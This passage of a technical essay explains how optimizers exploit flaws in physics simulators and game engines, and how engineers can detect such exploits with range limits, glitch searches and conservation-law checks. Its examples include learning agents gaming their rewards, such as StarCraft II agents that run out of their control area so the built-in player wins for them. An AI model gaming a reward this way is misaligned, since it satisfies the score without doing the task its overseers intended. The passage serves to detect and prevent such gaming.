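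Sims's simulator applied drag to each exposed surface of a swimmer in proportion to the surface's area and its speed perpendicular to its face. Sims called this a simple approximation that didn't include the motion of the fluid, but found it good enough for realistic-looking swimming. A surface sliding along its own plane met no drag, so a thin blade could move edge-on through the water with almost no resistance.

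The formula could also underestimate thrust. It made force proportional to speed, so the total push from a stroke depended only on the stroke's length. A paddle that moved back fast and returned slowly therefore gave a stationary creature no net push. At the size of a fish, real drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so the same motion does produce thrust.

MuJoCo's *Fluid forces* describes two stateless models in which drag grows with the square of speed. The simpler one treats each body as a box and computes the box's size from the body's mass distribution. A light rod with a weight at each end gets a box 73 per cent longer than the rod. A search that can move ballast inside a body can therefore reduce the drag without changing the outer shape.

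The other model treats each part as an ellipsoid and has five adjustable coefficients, three for drag and two for lift. It extends a model of falling cards to three dimensions and was intended for insect flight. The developers chose drag terms that may overestimate energy loss, partly because drag makes the equations easier to solve.

Neither Sims's formula nor MuJoCo's accounts for the effect of one part's wake on another part. Suppose a search over body shapes puts ten parallel blades on a paddle, a millimetre apart. The simulator applies full drag to each blade, so the paddle pushes about ten times as hard as one blade. In real water, the blades would carry the water between them along and behave much like a single block.

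### A flapping plate with false thrust

A robot moves a thin disc, 10 centimetres in radius, back and forth through water with its flat side leading. The usual formula for drag is ½*ρCAv*², where *ρ* is the density of water, *A* is the disc's area and *C* is a measured coefficient, here about 1.2. This gives 18.8 newtons at 1 m/s and 4.7 newtons at 0.5 m/s. If the disc goes back at 1 m/s and returns at 0.5 m/s, the backward stroke takes a third of the time. With the robot held still, the average thrust is:

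18.8 × ⅓ − 4.7 × ⅔ = 3.1 newtons

This calculation doesn't include stroke length. The robot gets 3.1 newtons whether the disc moves a metre or a centimetre each way, so an optimizer can choose a tiny, fast flutter without losing any force.

A real disc has to reverse the surrounding water as well as itself. For a thin disc of radius *r*, MuJoCo's formula for the added mass of an ellipsoid reduces to (8/3)*ρr*³, or 2.7 kg here. If the motor can push with 30 newtons, a disc with negligible mass reaches only about 0.34 m/s in a 1-centimetre stroke, because it must brake for half the stroke. At that speed, the same drag formula gives less than 0.4 newtons of thrust, even with the best possible rhythm. With a 1-millimetre stroke, it gives less than 0.04 newtons. The added mass contributes no average thrust, because its forces cancel over a full cycle.

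Even these lower figures are doubtful, because the simulation leaves out the wake. Engineers usually measure *C* in a steady stream, but a disc that reverses every centimetre keeps meeting water it has just set in motion. An energy check would not reveal the problem, since the simulated drag removes energy throughout.

Including added mass helps only if the simulator lets it vary correctly with direction. Gazebo, a general robot simulator, puts added mass into the inertia matrix, which can hold a different value for each direction. Stonefish, a simulator for underwater robots, uses the average over all three axes because its physics library allows only one mass per body. For the disc, that average is 0.9 kg, while the correct value is 2.7 kg face-on and almost zero edge-on. This makes the disc too easy to flap and too hard to slice through the water.

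### The robotic fish that fluttered

Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* with a soft robotic fish whose single motor bends a flexible tail. They trained its controller in MuJoCo with the ellipsoid model, in which thrust depends on the square of the tail's speed. That speed is proportional to amplitude times frequency, so a 40-degree stroke once a second gives the same thrust as a 4-degree stroke ten times a second.

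Controllers that directly commanded the motor angle settled on the fast flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't stop this, because a controller could reach the same speed with a smaller, faster stroke. Smoothing the commands pushed the frequency even higher.

Maloney and colleagues instead let the controller set the size, shape and frequency of a rhythmic stroke, and capped the frequency at the top of the range they had used to fit the water model. The controller worked on the real fish in an outdoor pool without further tuning. The fish came within 5 centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 trials with a fixed target, and in 5 of 8 trials in which it was disturbed. The researchers expected the flutter to fail on hardware, though they qualify that prediction later in the paper.

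The cap mattered because there is little reason to trust the fitted coefficients for strokes much faster than those recorded. The tail fin's angular drag coefficient came out at 18.3, compared with MuJoCo's default of 1.5, and one of its lift coefficients at 10.1 instead of 1.0. A real fin gets much of its thrust from vortices, which a stateless model can't represent, so the fit inflated the coefficients to compensate. The fitted values therefore reflect the recorded strokes more than the fin itself.

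The alternative is to simulate the fluid, but a more elaborate method isn't always more accurate. *Simple Models, Real Swimming* (2026) rejects the material point method, which represents matter as moving particles, because it has produced physically inaccurate forces between robot and fluid. For some tasks, though, the flow matters too much to leave out. *Egocentric Station Holding of Robotic Fish in Unknown Turbulent Background Flow* (2026) trains a robotic fish to hold its position in turbulence, using computational fluid dynamics on graphics processors.

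### Lift without its drag

In steady flow, lift acts at right angles to a wing's motion through the air, so it does no work. The lift terms in MuJoCo's ellipsoid model have this property by construction. On a real wing, producing lift also creates extra drag. A simulator that leaves out this drag lets a glider travel too far, but the glider still can't gain energy in still air.

A formula that points lift in the wrong direction can supply free energy. In early versions of the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, players built "infinite gliders", engineless craft that kept accelerating when they flapped their control surfaces rapidly. The Kerbal Space Program Wiki's *Infinite glider* says they could possibly reach 1 to 6 kilometres per second or more. In a forum post, *How to infiniglide*, one player worked out the likely cause. The game rotated the velocity along with the control surface,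 then computed lift at right angles to the rotated velocity. Deflecting a surface by 20 degrees could therefore tilt its lift 20 degrees forward, turning about a third of it into thrust. New aerodynamics in version 1.0 stopped the gliders from working.

An engineer can test for this error before starting a search by feeding many random velocities and spins into the drag and lift formulas and calculating the power the fluid supplies to the body. In still air or water, that power should never be positive. Added mass needs separate treatment, because a body can recover energy it has put into the surrounding water. The flapping disc would pass this test, but the infinite glider would fail.

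### Soft bodies made of springs and elements

Simulating a soft body exactly would require tracking the stress at every point inside it. A mass-spring lattice approximates the body as point masses joined by springs. *Evolution Gym* (2022), a benchmark for evolving robots made of square voxels, uses this method because it is fast enough to train a robot in minutes. Researchers still use it, for example in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026). The simulator in *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019) joins its voxels with beams, which also resist bending, and takes 8,831 timesteps to simulate four seconds.

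Rubber and muscle get thinner when they stretch, so their volume stays almost constant. A three-dimensional lattice of springs that is equally stiff in every direction thins only about half as much, so stretching it by 10 per cent increases its volume by about 5 per cent. Simulated muscles can make the error much larger. In the Evolution Gym experiments of *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024), the controller can set a muscle voxel's length to anything from 0.6 to 1.6 times its resting length. If the voxel's height stays the same, its area grows 2.7-fold between those limits. A muscle with a fixed volume could not change size this much, although an inflatable robot could.

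**Inversion.** A spring's energy depends only on its length, and a triangle of springs has the same lengths as its mirror image. A hard enough push can therefore turn the triangle inside out, and it will stay that way. Simple elastic formulas also allow inversion. In a linear model, crushing a 1-centimetre cube of soft rubber to zero thickness takes only half a joule, while the resistance of real rubber would grow without limit. The usual fix is to add an energy term that goes to infinity as the volume approaches zero. Rejecting any trial in which a cell's volume becomes zero or negative takes less computation.

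**Artificial stiffness.** The finite element method divides a body into cells, called elements, and lets each one deform only in a few simple ways. The edges of the simplest rectangular element can't curve, so it resists bending too strongly. For a material with a Poisson's ratio (the amount it thins relative to its stretch) of 0.3, a square element is 48 per cent too stiff in bending, and one four times as long as it is thick is about seven times too stiff. If a simulated robot's legs are only one element thick, it could stand on legs that would buckle in reality. Dividing each leg into several layers of elements, or using elements whose edges can curve, greatly reduces the error.

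The evolved soft robots that vibrated across the floor exploited the timestep and the contact code, not the material model. Structural engineering provides much clearer evidence of optimizers exploiting artificial stiffness.

### Checkerboards

A topology optimizer decides which cells of a grid to fill with solid material, usually to make the stiffest structure from a fixed amount. With simple square elements, it often fills large regions with a checkerboard of solid and empty cells. *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization* (Díaz and Sigmund, 1995) traced this to the elements, which greatly overestimate the pattern's stiffness.

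Solid squares in a checkerboard touch only at their corners. If the whole pattern stretches evenly, two squares that share a corner pull on it with equal and opposite forces, so the corner stays in place and neither square distorts. The model therefore gives the checkerboard exactly half the solid's stiffness in every direction, with half the material. In reality, all the load would have to pass through single points. If the solid has a Poisson's ratio of one third, a real half-empty material that is equally stiff in every direction can have at most a quarter of the solid's stiffness.

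An engineer can expose a checkerboard's false stiffness by keeping the design fixed and dividing each of its squares into many smaller elements. The calculated stiffness then falls sharply. Rerunning the optimizer on a finer grid doesn't help, because it produces a finer checkerboard with the same false stiffness.

Sigmund and Petersson's *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* surveys the repairs and their drawbacks. One repair uses elements that can deform in more ways. Another uses a filter that blends each cell with its neighbours within a fixed radius, so that the design can't alternate from one cell to the next. The commercial program Tosca Structure applies a filter by default, although SIMULIA's *Settings of the Mesh Filter* warns that the default radius may be too large for a coarse grid.

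### Airfoils with a bump for every test

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) used an optimizer to reduce the drag of an airfoil, or wing cross-section, that he had designed for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. The optimizer minimized drag at a single lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the wing produces for its size and speed. With 40 free shape parameters, the calculated drag fell by 13 per cent at that lift coefficient but rose at nearly every other one.

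The optimizer had raised a small bump on the surface. Air flowing over this kind of wing separates from the surface for a short distance and then reattaches, leaving a pocket of slow air that increases drag. The bump filled the pocket. When the lift changes, the pocket moves, and the bump then makes the drag worse. Drela tried sampling more lift settings:

| Settings sampled | Free parameters | Bumps | Result at other settings |
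|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | Worse than the original outside a very narrow range |
| 2 | 60 | 2 | Still worse, but less severely |
| 6 | 90 | 6 | Slightly better than the original over part of the range |

The same thing happened with an airfoil designed for flight near the speed of sound. Drag fell by 37 per cent at Mach 0.74, the only speed sampled, but rose considerably at lower speeds.

Drela blames the way he posed the problem, not the flow solver, so this case differs from the checkerboard. A real wing with the bump might well have less drag at the sampled setting. But the drag figures come from the same solver that guided the search, and the bumps are as small as the smallest flow features that affect drag, so only a wind-tunnel test could show whether the 13 per cent is real. The optimized surfaces also had slight ripples, which remained because they added almost no calculated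 drag.

He concludes that the number of sampled conditions must grow roughly in proportion to the number of shape parameters, which soon requires a lot of computation. Using fewer parameters or limiting the surface's curvature requires less, but may exclude good designs. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes another fix, minimizing drag at one speed while capping it at another.

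### Formulas outside their range

William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for a new carbon molecule similar to the football-shaped buckyball. The physicists had thoroughly checked their model of the forces between atoms, but evolution found very low energies by placing all the atoms at one point. After they patched the model to prevent this, evolution again found very low energies by breaking a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues don't name the energy model or the law broken after the patch.

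A common formula shows how a well-checked model can fail like this. The Buckingham potential gives the energy of two atoms at distance *r* as

*A* e^(−*Br*) − *C*/*r*⁶

where *A*, *B* and *C* are positive constants fitted to a particular material. At ordinary distances it behaves sensibly, and atoms that get too close repel each other. But as *r* approaches zero, the first term levels off at *A* while the second goes to minus infinity. In an ordinary simulation, atoms rarely have enough energy to get past the repulsion. A search that places atoms wherever it likes can skip over it.

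The water formula for the robotic fish failed in much the same way. It matched the strokes in the recordings, but the optimizer moved outside the recorded range because the formula gave better scores there. An expert's scoring rule can fail like this too. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, and scored the results by a standard geological criterion. According to Lehman and colleagues, the winning layouts were chaotic piles of rock that no specialist would have accepted.

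A patch like the physicists' excludes one bad region at a time, so the search can still find the next. Maloney and colleagues' cap on frequency keeps the search within the formula's validity domain, the range where somebody has compared the formula with measurements. The equivalent for the carbon model would be a minimum distance between atoms, and for a soft robot, a maximum strain. A range check would also have rejected an evolved lens system that Lehman and colleagues describe, which performed twice as well as earlier designs but included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

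Limiting each variable separately may not be enough. A water model fitted to large slow strokes and small fast ones covers the full range of both amplitude and frequency, but nobody has tested it on strokes that are large and fast. The engineer should compare each winning motion with the nearest measured one. If the two are very different, the result may still be real, but it needs a new measurement or a more detailed simulation before anyone builds the design.

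## Searching for glitches as speedrunners and game testers do

A range check protects a simulator only where somebody knows that a formula fails. To find other weak places, an engineer can try to break the simulator before the real search begins. Video-game speedrunners have been doing something similar for decades. They compete to finish a game in the shortest possible time, and because they can't change its physics, many look for errors in it. *Super Mario Bros.* came out in 1985, and players were still setting records on it in 2023.

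### How speedrunners search

Speedrunners often use an emulator, a program that imitates a games console. For a tool-assisted speedrun, they write the controller inputs in advance, frame by frame. They can save the console's whole state before a difficult jump, try an input, then reload and try another. Scripts can read a character's exact position from memory, or change it to test an idea.

Speedrunners and game testers also keep public catalogues of the glitches they find. In *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, Forward, Limmer and colleagues (2024) took 237 glitches in four Mario games from one such catalogue and sorted them by the programming weakness behind them. They attributed 45 per cent to errors of time and state, such as running two steps in the wrong order. They reproduced nearly all the glitches in the three older games, but inferred the causes from what happened on screen,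 without reading the source code.

According to Forward and colleagues, glitch hunters rarely use security researchers' automated methods, such as feeding a program random inputs. Instead, they take apart the game's code, try to recreate glitches from isolated reports, or repeat an action in the hope of causing a glitch. Players of *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* suspected for years that they could get past a barrier before somebody did it by accident, and they needed several more years to reproduce it.

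An emulator is a simulator, so a glitch may work in the emulator and fail on the console. Players therefore normally replay tool-assisted runs of *Super Mario 64* on real hardware. TASVideos notes that one family of glitches often crashes the game there.

### Quake III: jump height and frame rate

In the shooter *Quake III Arena*, the height of a jump depends on the frame rate. *The DEFINITIVE fps physics post cloned* is Survivor's repost of an explanation that a player called Coriolis wrote in August 2000. The game normally updates a player's movement once per frame, then rounds the velocity to whole units per second. A jump starts at 270 units per second and gravity is 800 units per second squared, so the jump should reach 270²/(2 × 800), or about 45.6 units.

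At 125 frames a second, an update lasts 8 milliseconds and gravity should take 6.4 off the upward speed. That would reduce 270 to 263.6, which rounds to 264, so the player loses only 6. Every update starts from a whole number, so the same error recurs each time, and gravity is in effect 750. The table applies this arithmetic to other update lengths:

| Update | Correct loss of speed | Actual loss | Effective gravity | Jump height |
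|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 ms | 8.8 | 9 | 818 | 44.6 |
| 8 ms | 6.4 | 6 | 750 | 48.6 |
| 4 ms | 3.2 | 3 | 750 | 48.6 |
| 3 ms | 2.4 | 2 | 667 | 54.7 |
| 2 ms | 1.6 | 2 | 1,000 | 36.5 |

An engineer who halved the timestep from 8 to 4 milliseconds would see no change and might rule out the timestep as a cause. Halving it again would cut the jump by a quarter. Smaller timesteps don't converge on the right answer, because every update rounds to a whole unit, however short it is. Below 0.625 milliseconds, gravity would take off less than half a unit per update, which rounds to zero, so it would have no effect.

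Coriolis got the mechanism right but seems to have got the sign wrong, since the post recommends frame rates where the correct loss has a fraction *above* one half. A player in the same thread reported making one jump at 125 frames a second but failing it at 170, a rate on Coriolis's list. OpenArena Wiki's *Game physics*, which covers a game built on the same engine, also lists jumps as higher than the exact height at 125 frames a second and lower at 90.

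OpenArena offers two repairs. A fixed update length gives every player the same error, and storing fractional values removes the error. But people had designed levels around the old jump height, so the exact physics makes some jumps on those levels impossible. Another game, Xonotic, had the same problem with *Quake III* maps. Its *Compensate for Q3 frametime-dependent gravity in configs and jump pad code* describes a jump pad that threw players into the side of a pillar until the developers adjusted the pad to copy the behaviour at 125 frames a second. Controllers trained in a faulty simulator can depend on its errors in the same way.

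### Super Mario 64: invisible copies of the floor

*Super Mario 64* stores Mario's position as floating-point numbers, but when it looks for a floor or ceiling, it cuts each coordinate down to a 16-bit integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. In an example from Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe*, a coordinate of 40,000 becomes 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536, and the game finds whatever floor lies there in the real level. As a result, invisible copies of the level's floors and ceilings, which players call parallel universes, repeat every 65,536 units in each direction.

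The copies have no walls or objects, because the game checks those with the full floating-point position. The two checks use different positions for Mario, and an optimizer could use this kind of mismatch to walk around every obstacle in a level. Mario needs enormous speed to reach a copy because there is nothing to stand on in between. An engineer can look for this error by listing the number format each stage of a simulator uses and testing positions just beyond the limit of the smallest format.

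### The platform that rose for three days

One level of *Super Mario 64* has platforms that bob up and down in lava. In the version for the Wii console, they also rise very slowly. Kotaku Australia reports that a player called Andru discovered this after leaving the game idle. The discovery excited a group of players who were trying to finish the game with as few presses of the jump button as possible, because after three days a platform would be high enough to save them a press.

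The cause was a conversion between number formats. Dolphin (2018), a progress report from the developers of a Wii emulator, explains that the game calculates a platform's position in double precision and then converts it to single precision. The original console rounds the result to the nearest value. The Wii version does the conversion in a way that the processor's documentation leaves undefined, and the processor drops the extra digits. This moves every position towards zero, so these platforms, which are below zero, rise. The developers first suspected the rounding mode, but the game had set it correctly.

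The size of the effect is plausible. Between 2,048 and 4,096 units from the origin, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00024 units apart. If a platform in that range moved up by half that distance at every update, with 30 updates a second, it would rise about 950 units in three days.

At first, the glitch appeared only on the real console. In Dolphin's bug report, *Rounding differences in SM64 (VC) (JIT bug)*, players complain that they can't build a tool-assisted run around the glitch because the emulator rounds correctly. A developer reproduced the rise within hours by switching parts of the emulator to a slower, more literal method, then needed about another day to trace it to the conversion. Comparing fast and slow implementations of the same specification helps locate bugs because any difference between them means at least one is wrong. The team already had more accurate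 conversion code but had disabled it because they thought no game needed it.

### Wall jumps and skipped checks

In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario can jump off the side of a wall, which the game normally doesn't allow. On every frame, the game moves him by his velocity without checking for collisions, then pushes him back out of anything he has entered, so his foot is briefly inside the wall. Each brick in the wall counts as a surface, so if the player presses the jump button on that frame, the game detects a block under his foot and gives him a new upward speed. A shorter timestep would make the overlap shallower, but even a shallow overlap might allow the jump. Resolving the overlap before testing for a jump would remove the cause.

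*Super Mario 64* has a related weakness that lets Mario pass through locked doors. The player has Mario pick up a rabbit and stand with his back to a door. When Mario puts the rabbit down, the game moves him back a few units to allow for his change in shape, without checking whether the new position is legal. A contact solver that separates overlapping bodies by moving them can have the same flaw.

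Players also combine errors. One team trying to get Mario past the water around a castle found that he could cross the water's whole depth in a single frame if he moved fast enough, which is a form of tunnelling. To build up the speed, they used the backwards long jump, which The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)* calls the game's most famous way to gain extreme speed. According to TASVideos, two players searched the level until they found a place where they could reach a speed of several thousand. Neither error would have been enough alone. An engineer who leaves tunnelling unfixed because nothing in the simulator moves that fast is assuming that no other error can supply the speed.

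### Q*bert and NERO

In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used an evolution strategy, a simple kind of evolutionary algorithm, to train neural networks to play it and seven other games. The algorithm starts with one network of about 1.7 million weights. In each round it makes 798 randomly altered copies, and each copy plays the game once. It then moves the original network towards the 50 best copies, giving the best ones the most influence.

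One network found a bug that nobody seems to have known about. When it completed the first level in a particular way, the game did not advance to the second. The platforms blinked, and the network collected points by hopping around until the game reached its time limit. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers of a different version of the game hadn't known about the bug. The strategy also found a known bug, in which the player lures an enemy off the edge, jumps after it and scores points without losing a life.

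The scores show how easily the search could have missed the first bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran their own method three times and their version of an evolution strategy from OpenAI three times, and tested each final network on 30 games. These are the average scores, from best to worst:

| Method | After the shorter training time | After the longer training time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple evolution strategy | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
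| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

Only one run in six produced the enormous score, and only with the longer training time. That network still scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in how long it had to wait before its first move. A single test game would probably have shown nothing unusual.

The robots in *NERO* evolved their wall-climbing wiggle when players put up walls for them to learn to go around. The loophole came from the Torque game engine, and after *NERO*'s developers closed it, the robots walked around the walls. Torque's developers could have tested ordinary walking for a long time without finding the bug, because an agent has no reason to climb a wall unless one is between it and its goal. A tester should therefore vary the scene as well as the controller.

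### Telling a glitch from permitted play

Most physics glitches are harder to notice than a crash because the game keeps running normally, and they may not show up in the score either. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, small teams of learning agents fight battles in the game *StarCraft II*. Dharna and colleagues quote Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, who says rewards were rising and the team thought training was going well. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in computer player then took over and won the battles for them.

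Speedrunners agree on rules about glitches and rank runs with and without them separately. The rules can also change. In *Quake III*, strafe jumping lets a player reach up to twice the normal speed. In *What is Strafe Jumping?*, Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin trace it to a bug in how the game calculates ground friction. The developers could have fixed the bug, but players wanted to keep strafe jumping, so it became part of the game.

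The users of a physics simulator have less freedom, since the real system decides what is possible. Even so, they should write down which states count as impossible before the search begins, when nobody has a high score to defend. For the cases above, a tester could use these conditions:

| Case | State that should never occur |
|---|---|
| *Quake III* | A jump from level ground that rises more than 45.6 units |
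| *Super Mario 64*, copied floors | A character standing outside the level's boundaries |
| *Super Mario 64*, platforms | A platform whose average height changes from one cycle to the next |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | A jump that starts in the air |
| *NERO* | A robot gaining height while touching only a vertical wall |
| *StarCraft II* | A unit outside the area that the agent controls |
| *Q\*bert* | Points scored after one level ends and before the next begins |

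The tester should calculate these conditions separately from the simulator. A check for mid-air jumps would miss the wall jump if it used the game's own test, which counts Mario as standing because it detects a brick under his foot.

### A search for impossible states

Besides ordinary training runs, an engineer can run a second search that rewards an agent for reaching an impossible state, whether or not that state helps with the task. The search works better if the reward rises gradually. For a wall, the reward could be the deepest penetration so far as a fraction of the wall's thickness. An agent that gets a fifth of the way in can then improve on that attempt, whereas an agent rewarded only for getting through would have no reward to learn from until it succeeded.

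The search should start from many saved states, especially ones with bodies already touching or joints near their limits. Saved states remove the need to replay everything before each attempt, which is why speedrunners use them too. The agent should also have the same range of commands as the controllers that will later train in the simulator, or it will waste time on errors those controllers can't trigger.

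For every suspicious run, the search should save the full record that the replay tests need, since a video isn't enough. Forward and colleagues mention a *Super Mario 64* player who people believe completed a level because a cosmic ray changed one bit of the console's memory. The analyst known as Pannenkoek offered US$1,000 to anyone who could recreate a rare glitch in the same game, and Kotaku Australia reported that nobody had collected it. A record of the memory and inputs would have let players check immediately whether such a glitch came from the game's code.

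After each repair, the engineer should replay the stored exploits and some trusted motions, then run the search again. The replays show whether the repair worked, but finding what the optimizer will do instead requires a new search. The hide-and-seek agents found new exploits after the researchers put walls around the endless plain. The engineer should also search again after changing the reward, because the StarCraft agents found different exploits under different rewards. When they earned points for damage, they let enemies recover their shields so that they could damage the shields again. In experiments without those extra rewards, they ran out of bounds.

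### When a search finds nothing

Test runs can miss an exploit by chance. If each training run had a one-in-three chance of finding the *Q\*bert* bug, three runs would all miss it 30 per cent of the time. After *n* independent runs without an exploit, the chance that any given run finds one could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence, which is 10 per cent after 30 runs and 1 per cent after 300. At 1 per cent per run, a team that later trained 100 controllers would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one exploit. These figures assume that the later runs use the same optimizer, reward, scene and training time as the test runs.

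The strength of the optimizer matters, as it did in *NetHack*. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the score overflows at 1 million, and the standard software for training agents on Atari games treated this as a loss of a million points. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), no earlier algorithm had scored nearly enough to trigger the error. The paper's algorithm, Go-Explore, returns to promising states and explores from there. Once the researchers had fixed the overflow, Go-Explore scored far above the human record of 1.2 million. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found the same error in three other games. In one of them, *Asterix*, an almost perfect agent kept losing its points, so a weaker agent could have received a higher score.

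Trial length also limits which errors a search can find. In 2024, a player called Sjmhrp found that rounding errors could slowly push a rolling log in *Super Mario 64* out of its place. The error had been there for 28 years, in one of the most closely studied games in the world, before anybody described it. Bailey reports in *Behold, a Super Mario 64 player discovered that a 34-frame loop repeated* that moving the log as far as possible would take 2.8 million repetitions of a 34-frame loop, or 36 days. Sjmhrp played only a few cycles and used a script to imitate the rest. In a search with ten-second trials, the log would never move by a useful amount. A search for fast runs would not have kept the trick either, since it has no known use.

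The engineer can measure how good a search is by planting errors in a copy of the simulator and counting how many it finds. The planted errors might be a narrow gap in a wall, a motor that gains a little energy when it reverses, or a previously fixed bug. If the search finds only two of ten, then finding nothing in the real simulator is little evidence that the simulator is free of errors. If it finds all ten, the result is more reassuring, though people tend to plant the kinds of error they already know about. When reporting a search that found nothing, the engineer should give this detection rate along with the number of runs, the length of each trial and the range of scenes and commands.

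## Checking conservation laws on the trajectories an optimizer selects

Conservation laws apply to every motion, so an engineer can check a recorded run against them without knowing what the exploit looks like. A tester who instead lists impossible states has to think of each one in advance. The runs most worth checking are the ones with the highest scores.

### The procedure

A robot with motors and feet doesn't conserve energy or momentum, so the engineer starts by listing the laws that still hold while a controller is acting. Four of them cover most simulated robots:

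| Law | Residual | An exploit that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum balance | Change in total momentum, minus the impulse from gravity, contacts and other outside forces | A motor with unlimited power |
| Energy balance | Change in mechanical energy, minus actuator work, plus dissipation | A body that slips through a wall at constant speed |
| Joint constraints | Distance between two points that a joint should hold together | Any error outside the joints |
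| Non-penetration | Depth of the deepest overlap | A body that passes a wall between two updates |

The engineer computes these residuals for trusted runs, such as ordinary walks, and uses them to set limits. The same program then checks the optimizer's best trajectories and, for comparison, trajectories from random controllers.

The program that checks conservation should take masses, lengths and shapes from the robot's specification, not from the simulator. If someone entered a link's mass as 1.3 kg instead of 1.0 kg, the simulator can still perfectly conserve the energy of a robot with a 1.3 kg link. The program will find a residual only if it computes the energy with the correct mass.

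Researchers often don't check what the optimizer produced. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for training robot hands. Some papers report how far a hand sinks into the object it holds, but they measure this on a planned or recorded pose, before any trained controller has moved the hand. A controller can start from a reference pose in which the fingers don't overlap the object and still learn to squeeze them into it.

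*Midas* (2022) shows what such a check can find. It trained agents in the engine Bullet and in its own simulator, which prevents overlaps, and then tested both groups from overlap-free starting positions. In many of the Bullet agents' successful runs, the object visibly cut into its container, while the other agents' runs had no overlaps.

### A worked energy account

Suppose a 2 kg creature jumps. By the top of the jump, its actuators have supplied 20 J, friction and damping have removed 12 J, and its mechanical energy has risen by 15 J. The residual is:

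15 − (20 − 12) = 7 J

The actuators and losses explain an energy increase of only 8 J, so the other 7 J came from an error in the simulator or in the energy accounting. Converting the unexplained 7 J into the units of the score shows whether it matters. If all 15 J went into height, the creature rose 76 cm, but 8 J would have lifted it only 41 cm.

The engineer should first rule out a mistake in the energy account, because actuator work is easy to miscalculate. Suppose a motor pushes a 1 kg body from rest with 100 N, and *h* = 0.01 s. After ten updates, the body moves at 10 m/s and has 50 J of kinetic energy. Calculating the work in each update as force × starting velocity × *h* gives a total of only 45 J, so the account shows a false residual of 5 J. Using the average of each update's starting and final velocities gives exactly 50 J.

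If the engineer counts any energy change during an impact as dissipation, the energy account will balance no matter how much energy the contact solver adds. It's safer to calculate the work done by the contact forces and require that an impact with a fixed floor never adds net energy. The body that hit a penalty spring with 12.5 J and left with 1,012.5 J would fail this test.

### Tolerances that add up

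Rounding and time stepping leave a small residual even in a good simulation, so the check has to allow some error. Limiting the error on each update isn't enough, because small errors can add up. If the limit is 0.001 J, a creature that gains just under that on every update passes the check each time but gains nearly 10 J over 10,000 updates, which last only 20 seconds at *h* = 0.002 s.

Harmless errors are more likely to vary in sign. If each update had an error of 0.001 J with a random sign, the total error after 10,000 updates would typically be about 0.1 J. A limit of 0.5 J on the total would pass nearly all such runs and catch the creature that gains 10 J.

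The final total can also hide errors that cancel. A creature might gain 7 J from an error at take-off and lose 7 J to another on landing, so the total is zero even though the jump was much too high. The program should therefore keep a running total of the residual and record its largest rise between any two moments. Separate limits for one update, one second and the whole run will catch both sudden and gradual errors.

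### Setting limits and comparing with random runs

If an engineer records 100 trusted runs and sets the limit at their largest residual, another run of the same kind will exceed it about once in 101 times. At this rate, checking four laws on 1,000 harmless candidates would raise about 40 false alarms. An alarm is a reason to replay the run with one part of the simulator changed at a time, but it isn't enough by itself to call the run an exploit.

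The trusted runs should also be about as energetic as the candidates, because numerical error usually grows with speed. When that isn't possible, dividing the residual by the actuator work makes a slow walk and a fast jump easier to compare. In the worked account, the ratio is 7/20, or 35 per cent.

Comparing the best trajectories with random ones shows whether the search has favoured the error. If the residual is near zero in random runs and large in the best ones, the optimizer has probably found an error it can exploit. If the residual is equally large in both, the simulator is inaccurate, but the error may not explain why the best runs scored highest. It also helps to plot residual against score for the whole population, and to check saved candidates from earlier in the search to see when the residual began to rise.

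Random testing also finds simulator errors. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) altered the starting states of simulations in four physics engines and checked whether the results obeyed basic physical laws. It found more than 5,000 inputs that triggered errors, including errors in the gradients that engines supply to learning algorithms. But randomly changing the starting state won't necessarily produce the long, precise sequence of commands that an optimizer can learn. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) makes the related criticism that existing tests lack a comprehensive way to catch complex failures that appear during simulation.

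### Finding fifteen planted faults

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) tests how much invariants can reveal about a faulty simulator, using two standard learning tasks. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between its links, and Reacher is a two-link arm that moves its fingertip to a target.

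Reacher and Acrobot both represent an angle by its cosine and sine, whose squares must add up to 1. In Reacher, the link lengths and joint angles also determine the fingertip's position. Acrobot conserves energy when its motor is off and it has no friction. All these laws are polynomial equations in the numbers that the simulator outputs, so a program can check them directly.

The method's first stage, screening, computes each law's residual in a trusted simulator and in the one under test, then reports which laws have significantly larger residuals in the one under test. The second stage, attribution, estimates the law that the faulty simulator follows and searches for a single wrong constant that would explain the difference.

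Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted fifteen faults, one at a time, in their own versions of the two tasks. Seven were wrong constants, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0 or gravity of 9.81 instead of 9.8. The others included a missing term in the equations of motion, a forward Euler integrator in place of RK4, and two swapped entries in the reported state.

| | No noise | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
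| Faults detected by screening | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
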